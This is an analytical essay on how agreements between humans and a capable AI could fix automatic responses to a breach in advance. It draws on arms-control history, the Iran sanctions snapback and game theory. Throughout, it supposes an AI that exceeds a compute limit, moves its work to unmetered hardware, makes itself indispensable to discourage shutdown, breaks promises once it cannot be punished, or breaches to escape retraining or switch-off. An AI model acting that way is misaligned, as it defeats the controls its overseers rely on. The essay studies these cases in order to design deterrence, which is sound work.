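# Automatic responses to a detected breach of an agreement with an AI

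## What is an automatic response to breach, and what delay should it remove?

An automatic response to breach is a consequence that the parties to an agreement set in advance, and that follows detection of a breach unless someone acts to stop it. Sanctions regimes and commercial contracts contain roughly similar arrangements. An agreement between humans and a highly capable AI could also use one, since a late response to a breach by such an AI may be useless.

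Suppose an AI system agrees to a limit on its computing power, and in return its developer lets it pursue some projects of its own. One night a monitor correctly reports that the system is using 50% more than the limit. The engineers suspect a faulty meter. One official wants to cut the system off from its data centre, another points out that hospitals depend on it, and a third doubts that a few hours over the limit matter. By the time they agree on a response, the system has finished whatever it wanted the extra computing power for.

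The agreement in this story is a set of limits that one side accepts and the other relies on, whether or not a court would recognise it as a contract. A breach is conduct outside those limits, noticed or not. The trigger is the defined event or measurement that sets off the response, perhaps ten minutes of meter readings above the limit in this case. A broken meter can cause a false trigger, which is a response set off when no breach has occurred. An AI that finds an unmetered source of computing commits a breach without setting off the trigger. The response is whatever follows the trigger, and may be a penalty or a protective suspension, a temporary halt that limits harm while people examine the facts. An override is a power to stop or reverse the response after the trigger. Fixing a response in advance is worthwhile only if it amounts to a commitment, a step taken now that removes the later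 option not to respond or makes it less attractive.

### The parties, and the limits of the courts

The human party could be a developer, a government, a data centre operator or a coalition of these. The AI party is harder to define, because one running copy of a model could break a promise that every other copy keeps. Mohseni (2026), in *Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable under Capability Asymmetry*, mostly treats all the AI systems in use at one time, including copies and variants, as a single bargaining party. Mohseni's model requires only that the systems act as if they had goals, that each side can affect what the other gets, and that the outcome depends on what each would have if cooperation failed. On this view, the two sides need not negotiate explicitly.

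Existing law is little help when an agreement with an AI is breached. Salib and Goldstein point out in *AI Rights for Human Safety* that AI systems have no legal rights or duties and are the property of the companies that make them. The people or firms behind an AI agent may still be liable for what it does, which may be enough for a botched hotel booking. But Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi (2026) observe in *Proof-Carrying Contracts* that legal obligations would not by themselves give an AI a reason to care about breaking them, and that compensation cannot undo every harm.

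Salib and Goldstein propose giving AIs the legal right to make contracts, hold property and bring tort claims. But they doubt that a court could enforce a promise between humans and AIs not to destroy or disempower each other, because a breach would leave nobody to sue. They expect more from many small exchanges, such as computing power for the cure to a disease, which ordinary legal process can handle and which give both sides a reason to keep trading.

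Even with a plaintiff, a judgment needs someone strong enough to carry it out. Mohseni argues that once humans have lost their leverage over an AI, laws can still bind it only through another AI, whose own attitude to humans then matters, or through a constraint inside the AI itself. A device that commits an AI to future terms has the same problem, because the AI may later become smart enough to evade enforcement. Mohseni advises building such devices while humans can still halt the transition to more capable and independent AI.

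Ciliberto and colleagues prefer to prevent the breach. Their program, the Airlock, sits between the agent and its tools and runs a requested action only if the agent supplies a machine-checkable proof that the action complies with the contract. If such a gate covers every action that could breach the agreement, there is no breach to respond to. A limit on total computing is harder to enforce this way because the AI might find hardware outside the gate, so the agreement still needs a planned response.

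### Iklé's question

Arms controllers have worried about that question since the early Cold War. Almost nobody has written about automatic responses in agreements with an AI, so the arms control literature is the nearest guide, but applying it to an AI is reasoning by analogy.

The American strategist Fred Iklé, who later headed the US Arms Control and Disarmament Agency, thought that his contemporaries paid too much attention to catching violations. Iklé (1960), in *The Violation of Arms-Control Agreements*, a memorandum for the RAND Corporation, examined the likelihood that the risk of detection would not deter a violator unless he also feared consequences that outweighed the gains. He returned to the point in "After Detection—What?", an article in *Foreign Affairs* in January 1961. Roberts (2001), in *Revisiting Fred Iklé's 1961 Question, "After Detection—What?"*, quotes the article's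 central claim that even a very high chance of detection will not stop a state that thinks it can "discourage, circumvent, or absorb our reaction".

An AI could plausibly do all three. It could discourage a reaction by making itself so useful that switching it off would cause harm, as with the hospitals above. It could circumvent a reaction by moving its work to computers that the response does not reach. Or it could absorb the loss, if what it gained from the breach is worth more than what the humans take away.

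Iklé then distinguished two kinds of military reaction. Restorative measures bring back the situation that would have existed without the agreement, while punitive measures leave the violator worse off than if it had complied. He expected restorative measures to be a weak deterrent, and described the cheater's view of them as "heads you lose, tails we're even". The violator gains if it escapes a reaction and otherwise only returns to where it started.

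Let *g* be the gain from a breach that nobody answers in time, and *p* the chance that a response arrives in time. If the response only restores the earlier position, the breach is worth (1 − *p*)*g* on average, which is positive for any *p* below 1. If the response also imposes a penalty *L*, the average value becomes (1 − *p*)*g* − *pL*, which is negative only when *L* exceeds *g*(1 − *p*)/*p*. The penalty must therefore exceed a quarter of the gain if the chance of a timely response is 80%, and four times the gain if it is 20%. Slower responses are less likely to arrive in time, so they have to be harsher to deter equally well.

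However, people are most tempted to skip the harsh responses. Iklé wrote that those who want to deter violations must show that they are ready to bear a heavier defence burden and risk a sharper arms competition. He expected injured states to be reluctant, because they would not want to jeopardise more promising long-term policies over an evasion that had already happened. A further obstacle with an AI, Salib and Goldstein argue, is that a misaligned one already has reason under present law to expect its owners to switch it off, so threatening more sanctions adds little. If they are right, a penalty can deter an AI only when the agreement has given it something it would mind losing.

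The historical record mostly bears out Iklé's pessimism. In 1983 the United States discovered a large Soviet radar under construction near Krasnoyarsk, some 700 kilometres from the nearest border, in violation of the 1972 treaty on missile defences. When the two governments signed that treaty, such a radar had seemed very unlikely because the other side was almost certain to see it. *Securing Compliance With Arms Control Agreements* (Koch, Scheber and Guthe, 2018) argues that the Soviet government built it anyway because it assumed the American response would be bearable. Mikhail Gorbachev did not tell President Bush that the Soviet Union would destroy the radar until September 1989. This was the best outcome of the four cases that Koch and colleagues studied. The others were Germany under the Versailles Treaty, Iraq after 1991 and North Korea, and the prospect of a response did not prevent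 the violations in any of them. Koch and colleagues concede that a sample made up entirely of violations is skewed, and it cannot show how often fear of a response kept a state from cheating. They recommend working out the likely violations, and the responses to them, before signing.

Roberts revisited Iklé's argument forty years later. In the meantime, the United States had joined more than 30 arms-control measures, many with inspectorates, consultative commissions and sanctions. Roberts concluded that the problem had hardly changed, although the context had changed fundamentally, and found few cases in which compliance had been restored without a change of regime in the violating state. Agreements on AI face the same problem. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (2025), a study of how states could check one another's AI development, lists how to respond to a serious violation among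 the broader challenges that remain.

### Four delays and one deadline

The time between a breach and its answer has four parts. Detection runs from the start of the breach to the first signal of it. Attribution is the work of establishing that the signal shows a real breach and who committed it. Then someone has to decide what to do, and someone or something has to execute the decision. All of this has to fit inside the breakout time, the time from the start of a breach until the violator has gained what it wanted or can no longer be stopped:

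detection + attribution + decision + execution < breakout time

If the left side is larger, the difference is the response gap, which is how much too late the response arrives to deny the violator its gain or prevent the harm. American officials have long applied a looser form of this test. The Foreign Service Journal (2009) lists three conditions for calling a treaty "effectively verifiable", including that remedies can come in time to reverse the damage.

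*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) states the condition formally for two countries that have both paused their AI development. If the country that is behind secretly resumes, the leader is exposed until it has detected the advance and restarted its own programme, or until the pause expires, whichever comes first. That period must be shorter than the time the follower needs to catch up. In Gan's example, the catch-up time falls from 12 months at the start of the pause to 8.61 months after one year and 5.74 months after two, because computing power keeps growing even while both countries comply. A rule that allows a year for detection therefore suits the first day of the pause, but if a breach began in month 12, detection ten months later would meet the rule and still come after the follower had overtaken the leader. These figures come from an illustrative scenario about states and don't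 directly apply to an AI that breaks its word. The deadline probably shrinks in that case too, since an AI with more or better hardware needs less time for the same forbidden work.

The most familiar use of such a condition concerns Iran's nuclear programme, where breakout time meant the time needed to enrich enough uranium for one weapon. The Washington Institute's *Iran's Nuclear Breakout Time*, written by former safeguards official Olli Heinonen shortly before the 2015 nuclear deal, compares it with the total time needed to detect a breach and act on it. Inspectors might take two weeks to detect an open breach, and their governing board might take another week or two to refer it to the Security Council. A concealed breach would require environmental samples, and the first results would take at least two months. A second set and Iran's explanations would take about another month. Heinonen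 estimated that this would leave other states three or four months to act, and warned that a dispute over what counted as a breach could use up many months by itself.

The Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program* records that supporters of the Iran nuclear deal presented its 12-month breakout time as a buffer in which the world could respond. Sceptics doubted the buffer's importance. François Nicoullaud, a former French ambassador to Tehran quoted in The National Interest's *Iran Talks*, wondered why governments that could not respond in two months would manage it in six. The International Crisis Group noted that air strikes could begin within days, so a breakout time of six months differed little in practice from one of 24.

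Both objections place the delay in the decision, which is the delay that fixing a response in advance can most directly remove. It would not speed up detection. At Krasnoyarsk, the radar's ownership was never in doubt, and the years were spent on argument and pressure. The Security Council initially agreed on Iraq, then split as some members came to value the oil trade above disarmament. By early 1998 Baghdad had divided the Council enough to rule out military action. Roberts adds that governments sometimes find it more convenient to dispute the evidence than to act on it, so an apparent problem of attribution may be reluctance to decide.

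Still, some of the time that people spend deciding is useful. An engineer may use it to find the broken meter, and officials may use it to let a trivial excess pass, though that leniency has a drawback. Allan Krass judged in *Verification*, a 1985 SIPRI book, that verification deters militarily significant secret violations but does little to stop one side from stretching the limits slightly to test the other's response. An automatic response should remove the delay caused by arguing over whether to do what everyone had already agreed to do. Whether there is also time to check the facts first depends on the breakout time.

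### Degrees of automaticity

A response to breach can be more or less automatic, depending on which of the four steps a mechanism performs and which are left to a person. Research on automation has long used a similar division. In 2000, Raja Parasuraman and colleagues distinguished between acquiring information, analysing it, deciding and acting, and a designer can automate each to a different level. *Human-AI communication for human-human communication* (2022) gives the example of a cockpit alarm that calls out "pull up!". The alarm detects the danger and recommends a manoeuvre, but the pilot has to fly it.

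| Arrangement | Detection | Attribution | Decision | Execution |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sprinkler wired to a smoke alarm | Mechanism | None: smoke counts as fire | Mechanism | Mechanism |
| Cockpit "pull up!" alarm | Mechanism | Mechanism | Person, on the alarm's advice | Person |
| Snapback sanctions | People with instruments | People | A person starts it, then a default rule | People |
| Ordinary sanctions vote | People with instruments | People | People | People |

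A sprinkler is automatic at every stage, partly because it puts water on a fire without establishing who lit it. A protective suspension can also take effect before anyone establishes who is responsible, but a penalty cannot fairly do so. An ordinary vote on sanctions needs people at every stage, and if they do nothing, nothing happens. Under snapback, people still do most of the work, but suspended sanctions return by default unless a new decision keeps them suspended. To count as an automatic response, an arrangement needs at least this kind of default, where the response goes ahead unless people decide otherwise.

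A contract can be enforced without a person's approval. In Ciliberto and colleagues' example, a family's AI agent hires a travel agency's agent, and the Airlock holds the fee of 300 euros. If the agency's agent has not proved the job complete within 30 days, the Airlock ends the contract and refunds the money. Strictly, this is a response to non-completion, which a clock and a proof checker can establish together, and few breaches by a capable AI would be as easy to establish.

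There is also evidence against automating the decision itself. *Towards a criteria-based approach to selecting human-AI interaction mode* (2024) reports that automating the decision tends to bring fewer benefits, more problems and less acceptance from the people concerned than automating the other three functions. *Towards a Theory on Process Automation Effects* (2025) adds that at higher levels of automation people follow the situation less closely and miss system failures more often. These findings concern machines that help people with their work, and it is hard to say how far they apply to an opponent who benefits from delay.

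In the case of the computing limit, the developer could make a protective suspension automatic and leave the penalty for people to decide. Any meter reading above the limit would then immediately cut the AI back to its allowance, even if the meter was faulty. The engineers and officials would still have the same argument about the meter and the hospitals, but the AI would not have the extra computing while they argued.

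## Why would fixing the response in advance deter a breach?

Once its AI has exceeded the computing limit, the developer could sensibly decide not to respond, if only for the sake of the hospitals. But an AI that foresees this has little reason to keep to the limit, however sternly the developer warned it beforehand. A game with only two moves shows why.

### A threat that nobody would want to carry out

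Thompson (2025), in *Some economics of artificial super intelligence*, imagines a superintelligent AI that wants zinc, which humans own. The AI moves first and either buys the zinc or steals it. If it steals, the humans can do nothing, or they can pay to take the zinc back and punish the AI, perhaps by capping its electricity or keeping a bond that it had posted for good behaviour. An agreement with an AI has the same structure, with compliance in place of buying and breach in place of stealing. Thompson uses letters for the payoffs, but invented numbers make the reasoning easier to follow:

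| The AI's move | The humans' reply | AI gets | Humans get |
|---|---|---|---|
| Complies | None needed | 20 | 30 |
| Breaches | Let it pass | 100 | −10 |
| Breaches | Respond | −40 | −30 |

Solving such a game starts with the last move. Once the AI has breached, the humans lose 10 by letting it pass and 30 by responding, so they let it pass. The AI expects this, so it breaches to get 100 rather than comply and get 20. Now suppose that a mechanism responds to every breach and the humans cannot stop it. This removes the middle row, and the AI now gets −40 for a breach and 20 for compliance. It complies, the humans get 30, and the mechanism never has to operate. The humans do better by giving up the option to let a breach pass, because the AI breached only when it expected them to take that option.

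If responding would harm the humans less than the breach itself, they would respond even if they hadn't committed to it in advance, and the AI would know that. Thomas Schelling, an American economist who wrote about bargaining and nuclear strategy, distinguishes warnings from threats in *The Strategy of Conflict* (1980, first published in 1960). In his example, telling a trespasser that one will call the police is a warning, because one would want to call them in any case. Saying that one will shoot is a threat, because one would prefer not to. A protective suspension that does the humans little harm is closer to a warning, and automating it mainly saves time. Cutting off a system that hospitals depend on is a threat, so automating it also changes what the AI can expect.

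Thompson draws a more relaxed conclusion from the same game. Societies tolerate some crime because perfect enforcement would cost too much, and Thompson argues that they might sensibly tolerate some transgressions by an AI too. This is a fair argument against drastic penalties for trivial breaches. But Thompson considers leniency only after a breach has happened, and so overlooks that expecting leniency could encourage the breach.

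### Plans that are best beforehand and not afterwards

Governments face the same difficulty. Kydland and Prescott (1977), in *Rules Rather than Discretion*, give the example of a flood plain where the government does not want people to build houses. Its best plan is never to build dams and levees there, since sensible people would then live elsewhere. But once houses are standing, its best choice is to protect them. People expect this, so they build the houses and the government builds the dams. Patents raise a similar problem, because the promise of a monopoly encourages inventors, but once an invention exists, the public would gain most if anyone could copy it. Economists call such plans time-inconsistent because they are best when made but no longer best when the time comes to carry them out.

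Kydland and Prescott show how the mistake arises in a two-period model. Let *x*₁ be what people do in the first period, *π*₂ the policy in the second, and *S* a measure of how well everything turns out. A government that chooses *π*₂ only when the second period arrives takes *x*₁ as given. It therefore ignores how *π*₂ affects *S* through *x*₁, which is the effect of *π*₂ on *x*₁ multiplied by the effect of *x*₁ on *S*. In general, its choice is the best one overall only if one of these two effects is zero. In an agreement with an AI, *x*₁ would be the AI's decision whether to breach and *π*₂ the humans' response. By the time the humans choose how to respond to a breach, the AI has already made its decision, so deterring that breach is no longer a reason to respond.

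Even a strong, far-sighted official can let a breach pass. Kydland and Prescott point out that their policymaker takes the entire future into account and still does worse than one who follows a rule. The problem arises as soon as people can partly predict what the government will do, so the other side doesn't need perfect foresight. An AI that had read a few histories of arms control could probably predict the government's response well enough.

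A developer that expects many more dealings with the AI does have one reason to respond even after a breach has happened, which is that leniency now will teach the AI to expect leniency later. Schelling thought that people could make threats believable by staking their reputation in this way. This works less well when one breach could be decisive, because there may be no later dealings in which a reputation for firmness would help.

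Kydland and Prescott proposed simple rules, so that everyone can see when a policymaker departs from them, and institutions that make the rules slow to change except in an emergency. They suggested that the US Congress could legislate monetary and fiscal rules that take effect only after two years. By analogy, an agreement with an AI could let the developer soften the response, but only after a delay longer than the breakout time, so that softening it would come too late to help an AI that had already begun a breach.

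### Binding oneself

Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, described the general method two decades earlier: "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". His example is a buyer who would pay up to $20,000 for a house. The buyer makes an enforceable bet with a third party, agreeing to forfeit $5,000 if he pays more than $16,000. Any higher price would then cost him more than $20,000 in total. A seller who can see this can only accept $16,000 or lose the sale.

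The bet makes paying more unattractive but still possible. In the later book, Schelling works out that such a penalty must exceed what the person would gain by backing down. In the game above, the humans are better off by 20 if they let the breach pass. If a regulator held a bond worth more than 20 to the developer, and kept it whenever the developer failed to answer a breach, the developer would prefer to respond. This would require no machinery, but the response would still have to wait for people to act.

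Schelling also noticed that the seller can try to undo this kind of commitment by offering the third party a modest sum to release the buyer from the bet. Likewise, the AI can try to bargain with whoever holds the developer's bond or the key to a cut-off switch. Some everyday devices avoid this by leaving nobody to persuade. Schelling mentions the time lock on a bank vault and the numbered traffic ticket that a police officer cannot erase. Once the officer has written down the licence number, the driver has nothing to gain by making threats.

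The committed side leaves the other side with what Schelling, borrowing from accident law, calls the "last clear chance" to prevent the damage. But the other side may try to commit first. If it has already committed itself to the forbidden act, a threat can no longer deter it and only makes the harm to both sides certain. For example, before the humans have connected their mechanism, an AI might start a process that it cannot stop. *CLR's Safe Pareto Improvements Research Agenda*, from the Center on Long-Term Risk, raises the related worry that powerful AIs dealing with each other could use credible commitments to lock in incompatible demands. These risks are a reason to have the response in place before the agreement gives the AI anything to exploit.

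### How much a certain response is worth

The earlier estimate of what a breach is worth had a single chance *p* of a timely response. To separate detection from the decision to respond, let *d* be the chance that humans detect a breach and *r* the chance that they respond once they have detected it. Let *G* be the full gain from the breach, *gT* the part that the AI has secured by the time *T* when the response lands, and *L*, as before, the loss that the response imposes. A breach that nobody detects or answers earns *G*, and one that humans answer earns *gT* − *L*. On average, a breach is worth

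(1 − *d*)*G* + *d*[(1 − *r*)*G* + *r*(*gT* − *L*)]

Suppose that the full gain is 100, humans detect 90% of breaches, and compliance is worth 20 to the AI. These figures are also invented, but they show how the parts of the formula trade off:

| Chance of a response (*r*) | Gain before it lands (*gT*) | Loss imposed (*L*) | Value of breaching | Better choice for the AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 10 | 50 | 37 | Breach |
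| 1 | 10 | 50 | −26 | Comply |
| 1 | 80 | 50 | 37 | Breach |
| 1 | 10 | 0 | 19 | Comply, barely |

In the first row, the humans are as likely to argue as to act, and the AI does better by breaching. Making the response certain lowers the value of a breach from 37 to −26, even though detection and the penalty stay the same. Compliance becomes the better choice once the chance of a response exceeds about 64%, so the humans don't need complete certainty here.

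In the third row the response is just as certain but slow, so the AI gains 80 of its 100 before the response takes effect. A breach is again worth 37, as it was when the humans responded only half the time. Better monitoring would not fix this, because a breach would be worth 30 even with perfect detection. To deter a breach, the humans would have to raise the loss to about 69 or make the response take effect before the AI's gain passed about 61.

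Raising the threatened loss may strengthen deterrence. Schelling remarks that, for deterrence alone, no threat is too large unless its size makes people doubt it, because a threat that succeeds is never carried out. But after a false trigger, somebody suffers the full loss even though the AI has kept its word.

The response in the last row is purely restorative, a kind that Iklé expected to be a weak deterrent. Here it is just enough to deter a breach, because it is certain and fast and the AI would lose a benefit it gets from complying.

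### What the AI has to know, believe and want

The formula assumes that the AI already takes the response into account. To do so, the AI must know about the response, believe it will happen, care about the loss, and trust that humans won't punish it if it complies. Schelling worked out most of these conditions for people and governments, so applying them to an AI with unfamiliar goals is again an analogy.

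The AI's knowledge of the rule is probably the easiest part to arrange. In Schelling's view, a commitment that the other side cannot see needlessly sacrifices flexibility. A secret doomsday machine would be an extreme case. Humans can put the rule into an AI's training data or instructions. A human opponent can sometimes dodge a threat by being unreachable, but an AI cannot do that while humans control what it reads. However, humans would have to inform every copy that could commit a breach and any successor that inherits the agreement.

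Getting the AI to believe in the response is harder, because deterrence depends on the AI's own estimate of *r*. The AI may expect officials to find a way to call off the response, or it may take the announcement for another of its developers' invented test scenarios. A simple device could help, since outsiders can often see what it will do without judging its builders' intentions. Leskelä makes this point about commitments between AI systems in *Commitment ability in multipolar AI scenarios*, but adds that such devices are inflexible and that a more competent party may arrange its surroundings so that it can defect anyway. An AI could therefore fully believe in the mechanism and still expect to get around it. This risk depends more on the AI's skill than on whether its goals are strange.

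An AI's strange goals matter most when humans have to choose a loss that the AI will mind. In "The Diplomacy of Violence", a chapter of *Arms and Influence* (1966), Schelling writes that one needs to know "what an adversary treasures and what scares him", and that a threat of pure damage does not work against an unmanned vehicle. In *The Strategy of Conflict*, he doubts that the father of a kidnapped boy could work out the lowest ransom he would accept if he were the kidnapper. He also notes that a king who sends his daughter to an enemy's court as a hostage may be unable to convince the enemy that he does not secretly dislike her. An AI could likewise offer to forfeit something it does not value.

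Thompson is more optimistic. Whatever an AI ultimately wants, it will probably do better if it loses as few resources as possible in pursuing it, so a believable sanction on theft should push even a misaligned AI towards trade. On this view, losing electricity, computing power or money would hurt almost any AI because they are useful for so many purposes. That seems right for an AI with long-term plans that still needs those resources, but less convincing for one that wants only to finish a single task and does not mind what happens to it afterwards, or one that expects other copies to carry on its work.

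This uncertainty is another reason to respond quickly. If the response comes early, as in the last row of the table, nearly all of the deterrence comes from stopping the breach, so the humans need to know little about what the AI fears. A late response has to threaten a large loss to deter the AI, and the humans have to guess correctly what the AI would consider a large loss.

An automatic penalty does least to satisfy the condition of assurance, which is that a party that complies won't be harmed anyway. Schelling describes a game in which the first player gets 5 by defying the second, who threatens to cut this to 1. But if the first player gives in, the second does best by leaving it with 0. The first player can foresee this, so the threat works only if the second also promises to leave the first with 4 for giving in.

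An AI could easily be in the first player's position. Suppose it expects to lose the 50 whatever it does, because its owners plan to switch it off or retrain it. The penalty then cancels out of the comparison, leaving breaching worth 19 and complying worth 20, so the advantage of complying shrinks from 46 to 1. If a successful breach would also let the AI escape the loss, breaching becomes the better choice, worth −26 against −30 for complying, counting the loss.

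A mechanism that punishes every breach by an AI does not stop humans from punishing an AI that has complied. Salib and Goldstein (2024), in *AI Risk and the Law of AGI*, argue that giving AIs a right against being switched off would not solve this, because humans could not credibly promise to honour the right, especially as AIs became more capable, and because any benefit to one side would come at the other's expense. If they are right, humans also have to bind themselves, for example by placing the AI's reward with a third party who must release it on proof of compliance.

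### Would a capable AI keep its side of a bargain?

All four conditions could hold when the agreement begins and fail later, because an AI may become too strong for any response to hurt it. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares expect this to happen. In *AIs Won’t Keep Their Promises*, an online supplement to their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they consider an AI that humans can still shut down. It offers to devote a large share of the universe's resources to human wishes if humans let it grow into a superintelligence. Yudkowsky and Soares advise refusing, because nobody could punish the AI for breaking its word once it had grown.

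Yudkowsky and Soares also doubt that the AI would keep its word out of a sense of honour. People often keep promises that no longer benefit them, and the usual explanation is that a dislike of cheating evolved more easily than an ability to judge when a good reputation will be useful. Yudkowsky and Soares think AI training is unlikely to produce the same shortcut. They accept that weaker AIs may keep deals, especially after being trained to talk like honourable humans. But they compare such an AI's promise to one made by a four-year-old, which most people would not feel bound by as adults.

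In theory, an AI and its partner could trust each other by inspecting each other's reasoning. In 2014, researchers at Yudkowsky and Soares's institute, MIRI, described a program called FairBot, which reads another program's code and cooperates only if it can prove that the other program will cooperate with it. Two FairBots cooperate even if their source code differs. Yudkowsky and Soares conclude that two superintelligences might make such deals, but that humans cannot read an AI's mind well enough to take part. Humans also could not rely on mind-reading tools that the AI supplied.

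Salib and Goldstein think that bargains could last much longer, because continued trade may be worth more than anything one side could seize. In the invented example, suppose compliance earns the AI 20 in each round, a breach ends all further trade, and after each round there is a 50% chance of another. Compliance is then worth 40, slightly more than the 37 the AI would get from a breach followed by a certain but slow response. If the chance of another round is above 80%, compliance is worth more than 100, and the AI does better by keeping the agreement even if nobody would ever punish a breach.

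The argument depends on humans having something to sell. Salib and Goldstein reply that humans might, even if AIs became better at every task, because an AI's time could be so valuable elsewhere that it would benefit from leaving lesser work to people. They concede that trade stops protecting humans once this comparative advantage is no longer meaningful. Comparative advantage also explains only why an AI would rather trade with humans than ignore them, and doesn't show that trading is better for the AI than taking their land and power stations to run more machines.

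Thompson finds that patience may restrain an AI too strong to punish. Such an AI can seize everything once and find little to take afterwards, or it can take a moderate share in every period. If seizing everything yields 100 at first and 20 in each later period, while the moderate share yields 60 each time, the AI prefers the moderate share as long as it values the next period at least half as much as the present one. Thompson expects a machine with no natural lifespan to be that patient. The humans survive, but they have no agreement with the AI, since it gives them nothing in return for what it takes.

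Thompson's last case comes closer to a bargain that enforces itself. The AI has only one opportunity to take anything, and the humans produce only what they need to live until it pays them in advance for more. The AI cannot steal what does not yet exist, so it pays if it is patient enough. An agreement could work similarly if the AI performed first and the humans withheld what it wanted until they had checked the work. Another precaution, suggested by Schelling, is to split one large bargain into a series of small ones, so that a party that cheated at any step would lose more in future dealings than it gained.

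However, Leskelä warns that repeated dealings become less reliable as the stakes rise. Most agents would be honest while little was at stake, whatever they planned to do later, and an agent that could eliminate the other side would expect few future dealings to protect. A long record of keeping small promises is therefore weak evidence that an agent will keep a large one.

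## How automatic was the UN snapback of sanctions on Iran?

Under the 2015 nuclear deal, formally the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, Iran accepted limits on its nuclear programme and the UN Security Council lifted sanctions it had imposed since 2006. Putting them back would normally take a new resolution, which any of the Council's five permanent members (China, France, Russia, the United Kingdom and the United States) could veto. Kelsey Davenport of the Arms Control Association explains in Just Security's *What You Need to Know About Iran Sanctions Snap Back* (2025) that the negotiators worried about such a veto. They therefore arranged for the sanctions to return by default unless the Council voted to keep them off.

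### Reversing the veto

The rules are in Resolution 2231, which the UN Security Council adopted unanimously in July 2015. Its main text appears in the United Nations' *Security Council, Adopting Resolution 2231 (2015), Endorses Joint Comprehensive Agreement* (2015). The process starts when a state participating in the deal notifies the Council of an issue that it "believes constitutes significant non-performance of commitments". Nothing Iran does starts the process without this notice from another government. The state doesn't have to prove its case, and no inspector or court has to confirm it.

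The letter starts a 30-day period in which the Council must vote on a draft resolution to continue the sanctions relief. If no member submits a draft in the first ten days, the Council's president, who changes monthly, must submit one. If the Council has not adopted a draft by the end of the 30 days, six resolutions from 2006 to 2010 apply again from midnight GMT, as they did before the deal.

A resolution needs at least nine of the 15 votes and no veto. Snapback keeps this rule but changes what happens when a resolution fails:

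| What happens in the Council | Ordinary proposal for sanctions | Snapback |
|---|---|---|
| At least nine votes in favour and no veto | Sanctions begin | Sanctions stay off |
| A permanent member vetoes the draft | No sanctions | Sanctions return |
| Fewer than nine votes in favour | No sanctions | Sanctions return |
| No vote | No sanctions | Sanctions return |

France, for example, could send the letter, veto the draft and wait, even if the other 14 Council members disagreed. The Council could stop the process by adopting the draft, and the state that sent the letter could stop it by reporting that Iran had resolved the issue. Otherwise sanctions would return without anyone having to act, so the response was automatic once the letter was sent.

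The response was also all or nothing, because the six resolutions would return together regardless of how serious the breach was. Iran had said that it would treat the return of even part of them as grounds to stop keeping the deal, so a government that used the snapback to correct one violation risked losing every limit that Iran still observed. The returning sanctions would not, however, apply retroactively to contracts that companies had legitimately signed while the sanctions were lifted.

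The deal also had its own dispute procedure, in which a joint commission of the parties could try to settle a complaint before it reached the Council. Security Council Report's *Iran* (2025), a briefing by an organisation that follows the Council's work, gives this stage up to 35 days. On paper, the two stages together would take 65 days, well within the 12-month breakout time that the deal's supporters advertised.

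### Six years to send a letter

In practice, the UN sanctions took more than six years to return. Davenport notes that Iran was complying when the United States left the deal in May 2018 and restored its own sanctions. Snapback only penalized Iranian breaches, so it could not assure Iran of the deal's benefits even if Iran complied. A year after the US withdrawal, Iran began to exceed the deal's limits.

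*The JCPOA Dispute Mechanism* (Curtis and Lincy, 2020) reports that Iran itself announced a fifth step away from the deal on 5 January 2020, so detection was not the difficulty. Iran said it would no longer observe any limit on the number of centrifuges it used to enrich uranium. Nine days later France, Germany and the United Kingdom (the E3) started the dispute procedure, but they then suspended it.

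The United States was the first government to try the snapback, although it had already left the deal. On 14 August 2020 it asked the Security Council to extend arms restrictions on Iran that were about to lapse, and only the Dominican Republic joined it in voting for the proposal (Johnson 2020, *Pompeo’s Attempt to “Snapback” UN Security Council Sanctions on Iran*). Six days later Secretary of State Mike Pompeo notified the Council that Iran was in breach. Other members replied that the United States had lost its standing when it withdrew (Davenport 2020, *Nations Rebuff U.S. on Iran*). The American mission insisted that it was on "firm legal ground" (PBS, *UN Security Council rejects US call for sanctions against Iran*). It had an argument, because the resolution names the United States as a participant and its main text makes no provision for a participant that leaves.

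Thirteen of the 15 members opposed the American move, according to The Jakarta Post's *New UN council president stands by dismissal of US sanctions move* (2020). Indonesia's ambassador, who was president that month, concluded that he could take no further action without a consensus, and his successor from Niger agreed. If the letter was valid, the sanctions should have returned even without a vote. Its validity depended on whether the United States was still a participant. The resolution did not appoint anybody to decide that, so in practice the president and the other members decided it by declining to act.

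The E3 spent the next few years trying to revive the deal. Negotiations from April 2021 to February 2022 failed, and Iran turned down two more proposals later that year. Meanwhile, Iran was enriching uranium to 60% purity. The deal's limit was 3.67%, and weapons grade is about 90%. In June 2025 the board of the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), whose inspectors monitored the deal, found Iran in breach of its separate safeguards obligations. Israel and the United States then bombed Iranian nuclear sites, and Iran suspended its cooperation with the inspectors. The E3 sent their letter on 28 August 2025. By then, according to the letter, Iran had over 40 times as much enriched uranium as the deal allowed.

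About 2,300 days had passed since Iran first broke the limits. The sanctions returned 30 days later, so the resolution had automated little more than 1% of the delay. In Davenport's judgement, Iran's violations had by then brought it technically to the threshold of nuclear weapons, so the response came too late to deny it most of what it could gain by breaking the limits.

The snapback moved Kydland and Prescott's problem to an earlier step. Disagreement in the Council could no longer block sanctions, but each participant could still let a breach pass by not sending a letter. In the E3's *Joint Statement by the Foreign Ministers* (2025), the three governments explain that they had wanted to preserve the deal and settle the matter through talks. This was a reasonable aim, but a violator can expect its opponents to have reasons like this for not sending the letter.

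An agreement with an AI could avoid this by having a measured breach start the countdown. The IAEA was already reporting on Iran's stockpile, and if its report of an excess had counted as a notification, the 30 days would have begun in 2019. However, the governments might never have agreed to such a rule. It would also have restored sanctions on Iran within weeks for steps that China and Russia blame on the American withdrawal.

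### The expiry date

The E3 probably acted in the end because time was running out. The resolution and its snapback would expire on 18 October 2025 unless the old sanctions had returned by then, so the E3 had to send any letter by mid-September. They also had reason to finish the process before October, when Russia would take over the Security Council presidency, because after 2020 nobody could be sure that a hostile president would do what the resolution required. Security Council Report notes that the E3's own deadline, the end of August, would ensure that the process finished in time. The E3 sent the letter on 28 August, three days before that deadline.

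Until then, the E3 could put off a decision and still keep the threat of snapback. As the expiry date approached, waiting meant losing that threat, and Davenport doubted that the Council would agree on any new pressure afterwards. The E3 therefore had to make a decision they had put off through years of violations. But Iran also knew from the date how long it had to hold out. By analogy, an AI bound by an agreement with an expiry date would know when a breach would become safer.

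### Did the threat work better unused?

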